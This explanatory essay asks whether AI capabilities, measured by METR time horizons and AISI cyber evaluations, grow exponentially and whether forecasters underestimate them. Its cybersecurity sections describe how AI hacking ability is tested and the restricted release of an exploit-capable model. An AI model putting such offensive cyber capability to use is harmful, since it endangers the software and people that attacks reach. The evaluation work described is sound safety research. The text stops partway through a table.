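# Is AI improving faster than observers expect? The dispute, and the evidence from cybersecurity

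## What is being disputed, and the terms it uses

Researchers, forecasters and officials disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. They are mostly discussing large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can now write software and operate a computer as well as converse. METR (2026), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tracks the length of the software tasks that these models can complete, and estimates that it has doubled every six to seven months over the long run. Some researchers conclude from this kind of growth that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially. They add that most people expect a steadier pace and so keep underestimating what comes next. Since 2025, they have often cited computer hacking as an example. Sceptics reply that the measurements cover a narrow range of work, and that people remember the striking cases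 and forget the rest.

### Three claims

The argument conflates three claims, each of which can be true while another is false: that AI capabilities grow exponentially, that observers expect less progress than occurs, and that AI's ability in cybersecurity is good evidence for both.

If an ability doubles every six months and everybody knows it, its growth is exponential but surprises nobody. This is close to the position of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the exponential was "roughly what I expected".

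Observers can also underestimate progress on measures that don't grow exponentially. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results that arrived soon after the survey closed, the institute concluded that this expert was substantially underestimating progress. A percentage score can't exceed 100, so it can't grow exponentially for long.

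Cybersecurity might be a poor guide even if AI is improving exponentially and observers are missing it. METR found that the tasks AI can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at the screen) than in software and research. AI's skill level in one field therefore does not indicate its level in another, though its rate of improvement may be similar. Hacking tests also record only what a model did on a given day, so finding out whether anyone underestimated it requires a forecast written beforehand.

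### Doubling time

Growth is exponential when a quantity keeps doubling in the same length of time, called the doubling time. General AI capability has no agreed unit, so researchers need a measurable stand-in. A common one is the time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an AI can work alone. The horizon measures task difficulty, and AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

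The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same method to hacking. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the Anthropic model Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's own collection. In November 2025 AISI estimated that such horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months.

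The difference in doubling time leads to a large difference in horizon within two years. If H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is H₀ × 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of 8 months, a 16-minute horizon doubles three times in 24 months and reaches 128 minutes, or about 2 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it doubles about 5.1 times, growing by a factor of roughly 34 to about 9 hours.

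| Months elapsed | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 12 | 45 minutes | 1 hour 34 minutes |
| 24 | 2 hours 8 minutes | 9 hours 11 minutes |
| 36 | 6 hours | 54 hours |

These rows are arithmetic, not a forecast, and AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction either. But they show why the dispute is hard to settle quickly. After a year the two paths differ by a factor of two, and METR's error bars for a single model have historically been about that wide in each direction, so one new model's result is unlikely to show which path is right. The table also shows how a sensible person might guess low. On the slower path the horizon gains 48 minutes in the first sixteen months and 64 minutes in the next eight, so projecting the last period's gain forward always gives too low an estimate.

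Two objections concern what the doubling means and whether it will last. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They accept that time horizons have risen exponentially, but question the assumption that equal multiples of task length are equal gains in ability. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are scarcely harder for AI than shorter ones, so a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. (The worked example above starts at 16 minutes, within that range, though AISI's tasks are different from METR's.) A doubled horizon therefore means that task length has doubled, and whether the AI has become "twice as capable" is a separate and less clear question.

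Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) object in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data also fit an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. They fitted one to 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and placed its steepest point in June 2025. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. METR replies that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off. Later measurements do not look like a plateau. The best 80% horizon on METR's tasks rose from 1.5 hours in late April 2026 to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added a new model. Progress could still follow an S-curve and level off at some later date.

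### How researchers test hacking ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. It saturates when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The research group Epoch AI points out in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that this can happen well below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty tasks that no model could pass. Once a benchmark is saturated, two models may look equal when one is far better, and scores may level off while the models keep improving.

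The simplest cyber benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks. These are self-contained hacking puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string, the "flag", which it can reach only by breaking in. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must complete a whole attack made of many steps. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says these ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms.

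Scores also depend on the token budget and the scaffold that testers give a model. Models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the token budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons and up to 100 million on its ranges. It says the 2.5-million-token cap and a simple scaffold understate what models can do, but it keeps the cap because without it recent models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. A report that a model "cannot" do something may therefore mean only that it could not do it within a certain budget.

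### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Much of the argument depends on the difference between vulnerability discovery and exploit development, both of which are called "hacking." Vulnerability discovery means finding a security flaw in software. A programmer might set aside a fixed amount of memory for a user's name and forget to check that the name fits. Anyone who notices this mistake has discovered a vulnerability. An attack that uses the flaw also requires exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working way to misuse the software. In this example, the attacker would work out an input that overflows the memory so precisely that the program follows the attacker's instructions.

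*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes a proof of concept from a complete exploit, which matters for reading benchmarks. A proof of concept shows that a bug is real and that someone can reach it, but not that an attacker could do harm with it. Turning it into a complete exploit can be laborious. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, puts the human effort behind a sophisticated exploit at days or weeks.

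Finding flaws and developing exploits produce different kinds of evidence. The number of flaws a project finds depends on how hard it looks, and many copies of a modest model can search in parallel, so a sudden rise in discoveries may reflect a larger budget more than a better model. In a test of exploit development, researchers can give every model the same flaw and the same resources, which makes the models easier to compare. Discovery helps defenders directly because they can repair the flaws they know about, whereas better exploit development gives them less time to make repairs.

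Informed readers have disagreed about which skill advanced in the best-known case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. IAPS took Anthropic's assessments to show the greatest advance in discovery. Cheng and colleagues write that exploit development distinguished the model from its predecessors. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months after the announcement, reached the same view as Cheng and colleagues, and called the gain in discovery unclear.

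### Who the observers are

"Observers" includes the general public, journalists, government officials, security professionals, AI researchers and forecasters. Their expectations are far apart, so a claim about what "observers" expect can be right about one group and wrong about another. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2037 among the public and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of accurate prediction. If an AI reaches that level in 2029, progress will have been faster than the experts and the public expected, but slower than the superforecasters expected.

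Amodei makes a similar distinction. He found the technology's progress much as expected, and said his greatest surprise was "the lack of public recognition" of how far it had come. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also separates the groups, comparing academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. Neither survey has a separate group for journalists or security professionals. Evidence of what those people expected has to come from what they said and did, which is weaker evidence than a dated numerical forecast.

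### The announcement of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the new model had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic instead gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

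Anthropic mainly wanted to give defenders time to start repairing flaws before similar abilities spread, which it expected to happen before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. It also said it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Cheng and colleagues later named the model's ability to develop exploits as one of the primary motives. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June 2026 and, from October, to qualifying security professionals through a three-tier programme.

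Reactions to the restriction split at once. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called it a departure from the way companies had released such models. The software developer Simon Willison supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. Epoch AI attributes part of this disagreement to a mix-up, because some of the scores belonged to an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received.

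Before April, the evidence from cybersecurity consisted largely of trend lines, such as the finding in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In April, Anthropic withheld a product because of what it could do. Withholding a product means losing sales, which suggests the company was sincere, but it is also very good publicity, and most of the early evidence came from Anthropic. AISI soon tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 independently and found both well ahead of its 8-month and 4.7-month trends, but could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or an isolated jump. IAPS was more confident, describing an "accelerating trajectory" and judging a plateau unlikely.

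Anthropic's own descriptions of the model leave some doubt about how well cybersecurity represents AI in general. The company attributes the model's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, hacking should improve along with other work that uses the same skills. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does well across the board and is "strikingly capable" at computer security. If AI is unusually strong in one field, its performance there may overstate what it can do elsewhere, even if it is improving at the same rate in every field.

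## The case from extrapolating trends, and the base-rate reply

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, put the case for exponential progress in a short essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". It appeared on his blog on 27 September 2025, when talk of an AI bubble was common and many commentators thought progress had stalled. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

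1. In the early weeks of Covid-19, anyone who extended the curve of cases could see a pandemic coming, yet most politicians, journalists and commentators dismissed it.
2. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months for years, and AI's results on ordinary professional work have come close to those of human experts.
3. People who believe that progress has stalled rely on weaker evidence, namely the mistakes that today's models make or the small difference between one model and the next.
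4. When a trend has been steady, extending its straight line on a graph predicts the future better than most experts do.
5. So AI will probably keep improving at the same rate, and those who expect a plateau are repeating the mistake of early 2020.

The "straight line" appears on a graph with a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so exponential growth looks straight. According to a summary by PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, Schrittwieser extended the lines to predict that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would often surpass experts by 2027.

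Two sets of data support the second premise. One is METR's series of time horizons, which had reached about two hours at 50% success. The other is GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and graders compared the work of models and people without knowing which was which. Only the METR series shows exponential growth. GDPval measures the percentage of comparisons in which a model does at least as well as the expert, and it adds evidence that progress isn't confined to software. Both tests use tidy tasks. According to PPC Land, METR's tasks average about 3 on a 16-point scale of messiness, on which regular software engineering typically rates 7 or 8.

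Schrittwieser's employer profits when people believe AI is improving fast. But he produced neither data set, and one came from a competitor, so readers can check the graphs without trusting him. His position gives readers more reason to question which graphs he chose than whether they are accurate.

The comparison with Covid-19 shows that extrapolation beat informed opinion at least once, but not how often that happens. Epidemiologists also knew that cases were multiplying because each infected person infects others, whereas nobody has an equally good account of why task length should double every seven months. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a generalisation about trends and needs evidence from many of them.

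### Why steady growth is easy to miss

The third premise is the easiest to defend, because simple arithmetic shows how a careful observer can miss an exponential. Suppose a task takes an expert eight hours, and a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours. METR's method relates the chance of success to the ratio between horizon and task length. With a slope chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, the odds of success equal that ratio, here one to four, which is a 20% chance. One doubling of the horizon raises the chance to 33%, two raise it to 50%, and four to 80%. At seven months per doubling, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 28 months. For the first half of that period, somebody who tries the task now and then will mostly see failures and report that AI can't do it reliably. They will be right, but their report will be of little use for predicting what a model can do a year later.

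Epoch AI argues that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI already performs with some minimal competence. Where AI can't do a task at all, there is no trend to extend. Most of the future economic gains should come from such tasks, so a forecaster who only extends existing trends will underestimate AI too. The fourth premise therefore applies only to skills with a record of measured progress.

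Comparing two successive releases is even less informative. Suppose that new models arrive every two months and the horizon doubles every seven months. Each release's horizon is then about 22% longer than the last, although a year's releases together multiply the horizon by 3.3. A 22% step is well within METR's error bars for a single model, so even a formal test can't reliably detect it. A user chatting with both models is even less likely to notice it, because both answer most everyday questions well. A real plateau would also produce similar successive releases, so their similarity is weak evidence for either view, and Schrittwieser's argument here requires no more than that.

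### The S-curve objection

Schrittwieser's own comparison invites an objection. An epidemic grows exponentially only until it runs short of people to infect, and then its curve bends into an S. The standard equation for this, which appears in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), takes exponential growth and subtracts a term that is tiny at first. If A is the growing quantity, k its initial growth rate and K the ceiling, then

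dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Dividing by A gives a proportional growth rate of k(1 − A/K). When A is a hundredth of the ceiling K, growth is 1% slower than a pure exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% slower, so a doubling time of seven months would have stretched to 7.8 months, a change far too small to detect in METR's data. Yet at the old pace, A would reach the ceiling in only 3.3 more doublings. The sceptic can therefore accept every point on Schrittwieser's graph and still expect a plateau soon.

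Ge and colleagues add a reason to expect a slowdown. Besides fitting a single S-curve to METR's data, they modeled AI's ability as the product of two technologies, each with its own S-curve. The first is the base model, which developers improved by using more data and larger networks. The second is reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. It began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. They estimated that the base model's curve was steepest in November 2024 and that reasoning's would be steepest in June 2026. On this account, progress looks like one long exponential only because reasoning took off just as base models flattened. Progress would then continue only if another breakthrough of similar size arrived in time, and extrapolating the trend can't show whether one will.

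They prove that when several evenly spaced S-curves are multiplied together, growth is exponential at first, then slows each time one of the component technologies levels off. With two equal components, the doubling time doubles when the first levels off. This makes the idea testable, because growth should slow before it plateaus unless a new technology is added.

So far the evidence points the other way. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability with a single straight trend from 2023 onward and found that three had sped up. Two separate lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. This supports Ge and colleagues' belief that reasoning was a new technology with its own curve, but there is no sign that the curve is flattening. The three measures aren't fully independent, though. One consists of mathematics benchmarks and another of METR's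 mostly software tasks, and training in reasoning should help most in those two fields.

The statistical case for an early bend is also weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues report that their single S-curve has an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted their curve to the raw horizons and METR fitted its line to the logarithms. Using raw horizons in effect fits the S-curve to the last few models, since a 10% miss on a model with a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the total squared error, while even a large percentage miss on GPT-2, which has a horizon of a few seconds, adds almost nothing.

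### An eventual bend has no date

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the usual counter-reply in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). He accepts the sceptic's main point, that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, or S-curve, but disputes that this means growth is about to level off. He gives examples of forecasters who expected trends to level off too soon. United Nations demographers repeatedly projected that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and the *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that the growth of solar power would flatten, but birth rates kept falling and solar power kept growing. His third example is Ge and colleagues' curve, which the next model released after their analysis didn't follow. The example is a little unfair to them, since they called continued exponential growth plausible, but it does show how unstable an estimate of the turning point can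 be.

At least one prominent sceptic has changed their mind. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked "straight-lines-on-graphs" arguments for the early arrival of powerful AI, but in 2026 its author added, "It looks like I was wrong!"

These cases are selective, since each trend outlasted its doubters. Alexander also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the previous one reached its limit, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no country had enough reason to pay for the next generation. An observer who expected a new S-curve to follow each old one would have been right for decades before the record stopped rising.

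For someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander proposes a default called Lindy's law, by which a process will typically last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for t years, the chance that it runs for at least s more is t/(t + s). Dating AI's rapid progress from 2019 gives seven years by the time of the essay, and a chance of 7/9, or 78%, of lasting two more. Alexander states the complement, a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

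| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of lasting 7 more months (one doubling) | Chance of lasting 2 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) | 9 years | 94% | 82% |
| 2019, start of METR's series | 7 years | 92% | 78% |
| September 2024, first reasoning model | 20 months | 74% | 45% |

Someone who regards reasoning as a separate technology should use the last row, and then the rule no longer favours the trend continuing for two years. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a companion essay of May 2026, lists landmark discoveries on the way to current models, and the gaps between them are also uneven. After the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967, the next entry is modern deep learning in 2010, followed by entries from 2017, 2022 and 2024. The recent entries suggest that a new method arrives every few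 years, but the longer record includes a 43-year gap.

Lindy's law also assumes that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its life. But people are arguing about AI because it is booming, and booms attract the most attention near their peak. The figures in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high, although nobody can say by how much.

### How often technology trends continue

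A better base rate must include trends that nobody chose for being dramatic. Farmer and Lafond (2015) come close to this in *How predictable is technological progress?* They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester and beer, and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For the remaining 53, they took each possible point in the past, extended the average rate of change from the previous six years of data, and compared the result with what followed. This produced 6,391 forecasts, some reaching 20 years ahead.

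For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, they found no significant bias: costs were about as likely to fall faster than the extrapolated trend as to fall more slowly. At longer range, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though fewer records were long enough to test this. Some trends broke abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. If S-curves usually bent soon after people noticed the exponential part, the short-range forecasts would also have been too optimistic, but they showed no such bias.

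An unbiased forecast can still miss by a wide margin. Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk around the trend, so each year's surprise carries over into every later year and errors grow with the distance of the forecast. Applying their error formula to their estimates for single technologies shows roughly how often a trend delivers another halving of cost, which doubles what a dollar buys. If each technology is given twice the time its trend needs to halve its cost, the chance that the cost has at least halved by then is about 91% for transistors, 78% for solar modules and 70% for DNA sequencing.

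DNA sequencing comes last because it was the most erratic of the three, and Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were generally more erratic. It was also the fastest in their data, with a cost that halved about every ten months. METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, faster than any technology they studied. If it is as erratic as that speed suggests, it belongs nearer the 70% than the 91%. But METR's exponential fit explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, which suggests the trend has been unusually steady so far.

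Farmer and Lafond selected the 53 technologies after seeing that they had improved, which a forecaster at the start of a record could not know. They dropped nuclear electricity, for example, which grew more expensive. They mention that for several decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. This case only partly supports Schrittwieser's fourth premise, because the experts did worse than a trend line would have done, but they erred by expecting too much progress.

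Sceptics may also object that the costs of chemicals and transistors are the wrong reference class, and that AI should be compared with earlier AI. Funding and enthusiasm collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, during the AI winters. These episodes are good evidence about investment but weaker evidence about measured performance, because chess programs, for example, kept getting stronger throughout.

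Driverless cars are a closer parallel. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, uses them to argue that the full difficulty of some problems becomes clear only as engineers solve the first parts. Sixteen years after a promising robot race in 2007, driverless cars had covered millions of miles and still weren't ready for general use, because each success exposed them to new difficulties, such as fire scenes and wet concrete. A measured trend can therefore continue while the goal turns out to be further away than it seemed. The essay applied the same reasoning to language models, which at the time had succeeded only on tasks that a suitable person could do in minutes and without context. Models have since completed tasks that take people much longer. The point about context holds up better, since METR's tasks and GDPval's still come with most of the context supplied.

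Together, these records support extrapolating a trend for one or two doublings, and I would put the chance that it holds that long at about three in four. They give much less support to extrapolating it for ten. They all concern the measured quantity, not the distance left to a goal such as an automated software engineer.

### What has to keep growing

Forecasters don't have to rely on base rates alone, because they can observe some of what drives AI progress. Developers have improved their models largely by spending more on computing power (compute). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute had been growing fourfold a year while the horizon doubled every seven months, and compute growth then fell to twofold a year, the horizon would double every 14 months. Based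 on OpenAI's spending projections, the paper estimates that such a slowdown would begin around 2028.

Several sources of compute growth can't last. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023. The leading companies' compute has grown faster than that because they have taken a larger share of the world's AI compute, but they can't keep doing so once they hold most of it. A company with a tenth of the total, for example, can outgrow the world by a factor of ten at most. After that, keeping up the pace would require the whole industry to build faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

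Developers have also trained each model for longer. Epoch AI found that training runs had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of all scaling since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. Larger projects also take longer to build, and investors are likely to want results from each tenfold increase before they pay for the next.

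Data is the other input. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a very large model trained in 2026 might ideally use 400 trillion tokens of text, but Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before 2023, many of them low quality. Developers can stretch the supply by training on the same text several times.

None of this is a forecast that the trends will stop soon. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) examined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy and concluded that existing trends could continue to 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown, and the automation of AI research as a possible cause of acceleration. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, the growth rate could rise with capability, making growth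 faster than exponential. Most of the visible limits fall in 2027 or later, so they matter less for Schrittwieser's forecasts than for forecasts that extend the same trends into the 2030s.

### One record, two curves

Even if compute keeps growing exponentially, capability could grow linearly, exponentially, or anywhere in between, according to *From AGI to ASI*. The uncertainty is partly about how capability responds to compute and partly about the scale used to measure it.

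Suppose compute doubles every six months and each doubling adds 10 points to a model's score on some test, so the score rises with the logarithm of compute. Suppose also that each 10-point gain doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete.

| Month | Compute | Test score | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 15 minutes |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 4 | 40 | 1 hour |
| 18 | 8 | 50 | 2 hours |
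| 24 | 16 | 60 | 4 hours |

The last two columns describe the same models, but an observer who plots the scores sees linear progress, while one who plots task length sees exponential progress. Neither has made a mistake, and more data wouldn't settle which of them is right about "capability".

The example also shows that task length grows exponentially because compute does. Task length here is always 15 minutes multiplied by compute. If compute grew by one unit every six months instead of doubling, task length would rise in a straight line, from 15 minutes to 30, 45, 60 and 75. The score would rise more and more slowly, reaching about 43 after two years, even though the models would respond to compute exactly as before. In the example, the exponential growth lasts only as long as the compute budget keeps doubling.

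Treating one column of the table as capability itself causes confusion. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts METR's seven-month doubling into AI systems that are "over three times more capable each year". It extends this trend to systems roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030, while allowing that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. It also notes that in exponential growth each doubling adds as much as the whole previous history. Together, these claims imply that going from a two-hour horizon to a four-hour one is as great an advance as going from no AI to the two-hour model. Few people who have used such models would agree. Measured by test score, the step from two hours to four is worth 10 points, the same as every other step in the table.

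"Exponential" has a precise meaning when it describes a named quantity over a stated period, such as METR's time horizons since 2019 or purchases of AI chips since 2024, but "AI capability is growing exponentially" has no precise meaning until someone chooses a unit. The date on which a model first completes a given eight-hour task doesn't depend on that choice. Most of Schrittwieser's forecasts are of this kind, so they can be checked without settling the shape of the curve.

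## Tests of whether people underestimate: experiments and forecasting records

Schrittwieser's comparison with the early weeks of Covid-19 assumes that people misjudge exponential growth even when they can see the numbers. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s and found that the error is large. People may not make the same error about AI, because few of them look at a series of numbers. Forecasting records are more direct evidence, because forecasters gave a figure before anyone knew the outcome.

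### Exponential growth bias

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people short series of numbers, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before. The answers were far too low, an error now called exponential growth bias. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) explains that people multiplied by the same factor at each step, but the factor was much too small. If the true multiplier is e^b, they behaved as though it were α × e^(βb), with α at 1 or slightly above and β usually below 0.2. In this series b is 1, so with α = 1 and β = 0.2 the multiplier is 1.22 when it should be 2.72. Four steps after 148, a person using the smaller multiplier would reach about 330 instead of about 8,100.

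Seeing more data points can make people underestimate growth more. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers, with 20 seconds for each problem. For the series above, the equations they fitted to the answers give about 780 for students who saw three numbers, 440 for five and 320 for seven. They had predicted this on the theory that people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is split into more steps. Someone who follows every AI release may similarly underestimate progress. But all the groups sensed the growth rate about equally badly, and the students who saw more numbers gave lower answers because they were less willing to name a large figure.

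The bias also appears outside the laboratory. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which interviewers asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Somebody who answers "$1,200" and "20%" has underestimated the annual rate, which is about 35% because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only until the first instalment. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the bias persists when people have their own money at stake.

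*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) is the paper closest to Schrittwieser's example. It reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days. In one, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

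Two simple instructions reduced the underestimation. A three-sentence warning that cases were doubling, not rising steadily, partly corrected the guesses. In the last study, Lammers and colleagues told everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time, then asked for the number 15 days later, after five doublings (a 32-fold increase). Participants who first wrote down four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who went straight to the answer. Both instructions also raised support for social distancing. In the earlier laboratory work, extrapolating step by step had made no difference. One likely reason for the difference is that the Covid participants knew the doubling time, so they only had to double a number at each step.

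The size of the error also depends on how the data are presented. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), found that it shrank considerably when the numbers fell instead of rising. In an experiment during the pandemic, reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended epidemic curves. They badly underestimated growth on ordinary charts but came much closer on logarithmic ones. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. Logarithmic scales, cleaner data and a knowledge of mathematics all reduced the error.

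These results fit the public's view of AI only loosely. Most people see products and headlines, so they can't be extrapolating from numbers they never had. Their expectations probably come from what the current model can do and what others say about it. People who study the numbers usually see them on a logarithmic chart like METR's, which removes much of the bias. The experiments also assumed that growth would continue. Many exponential curves outside the laboratory level off, so a low guess may reflect sensible experience. Real forecasters err in both directions, and exponential growth bias can explain only the forecasts that are too low.

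### Forecasting contests from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. Two of them were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI systems could recognize actions in videos and images altered to fool them. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reported the first results.

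| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result is probably the most famous miss in AI forecasting, but its size was partly luck. Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous best score was about 7%, so if the forecasts had fallen due a day earlier, they would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters had also predicted that scores would not pass 50% until 2025, which was three years too late regardless of the exact due date.

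The forecasters may have been careless, or the contest website may have made them overconfident by limiting how wide a range they could give. Steinhardt checked this by paying Samotsvety, another group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026, four years later. Steinhardt had thought the original forecasts were too bold, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

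A year later, in July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probabilities for June 2023, and the outcomes fell near the middle of his forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) put the MATH outcome, 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had expected slightly too much. The MMLU outcome, GPT-4's 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but the professionals from the first contest did worse. Their median for MMLU in the summer of 2022 was 72.5%, and the outcome again fell far outside their range. So some people corrected their underestimation within a year of a bad miss, which would be surprising if underestimation came from a fixed flaw in how people perceive growth.

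The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament of 2022 was larger. It brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

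| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
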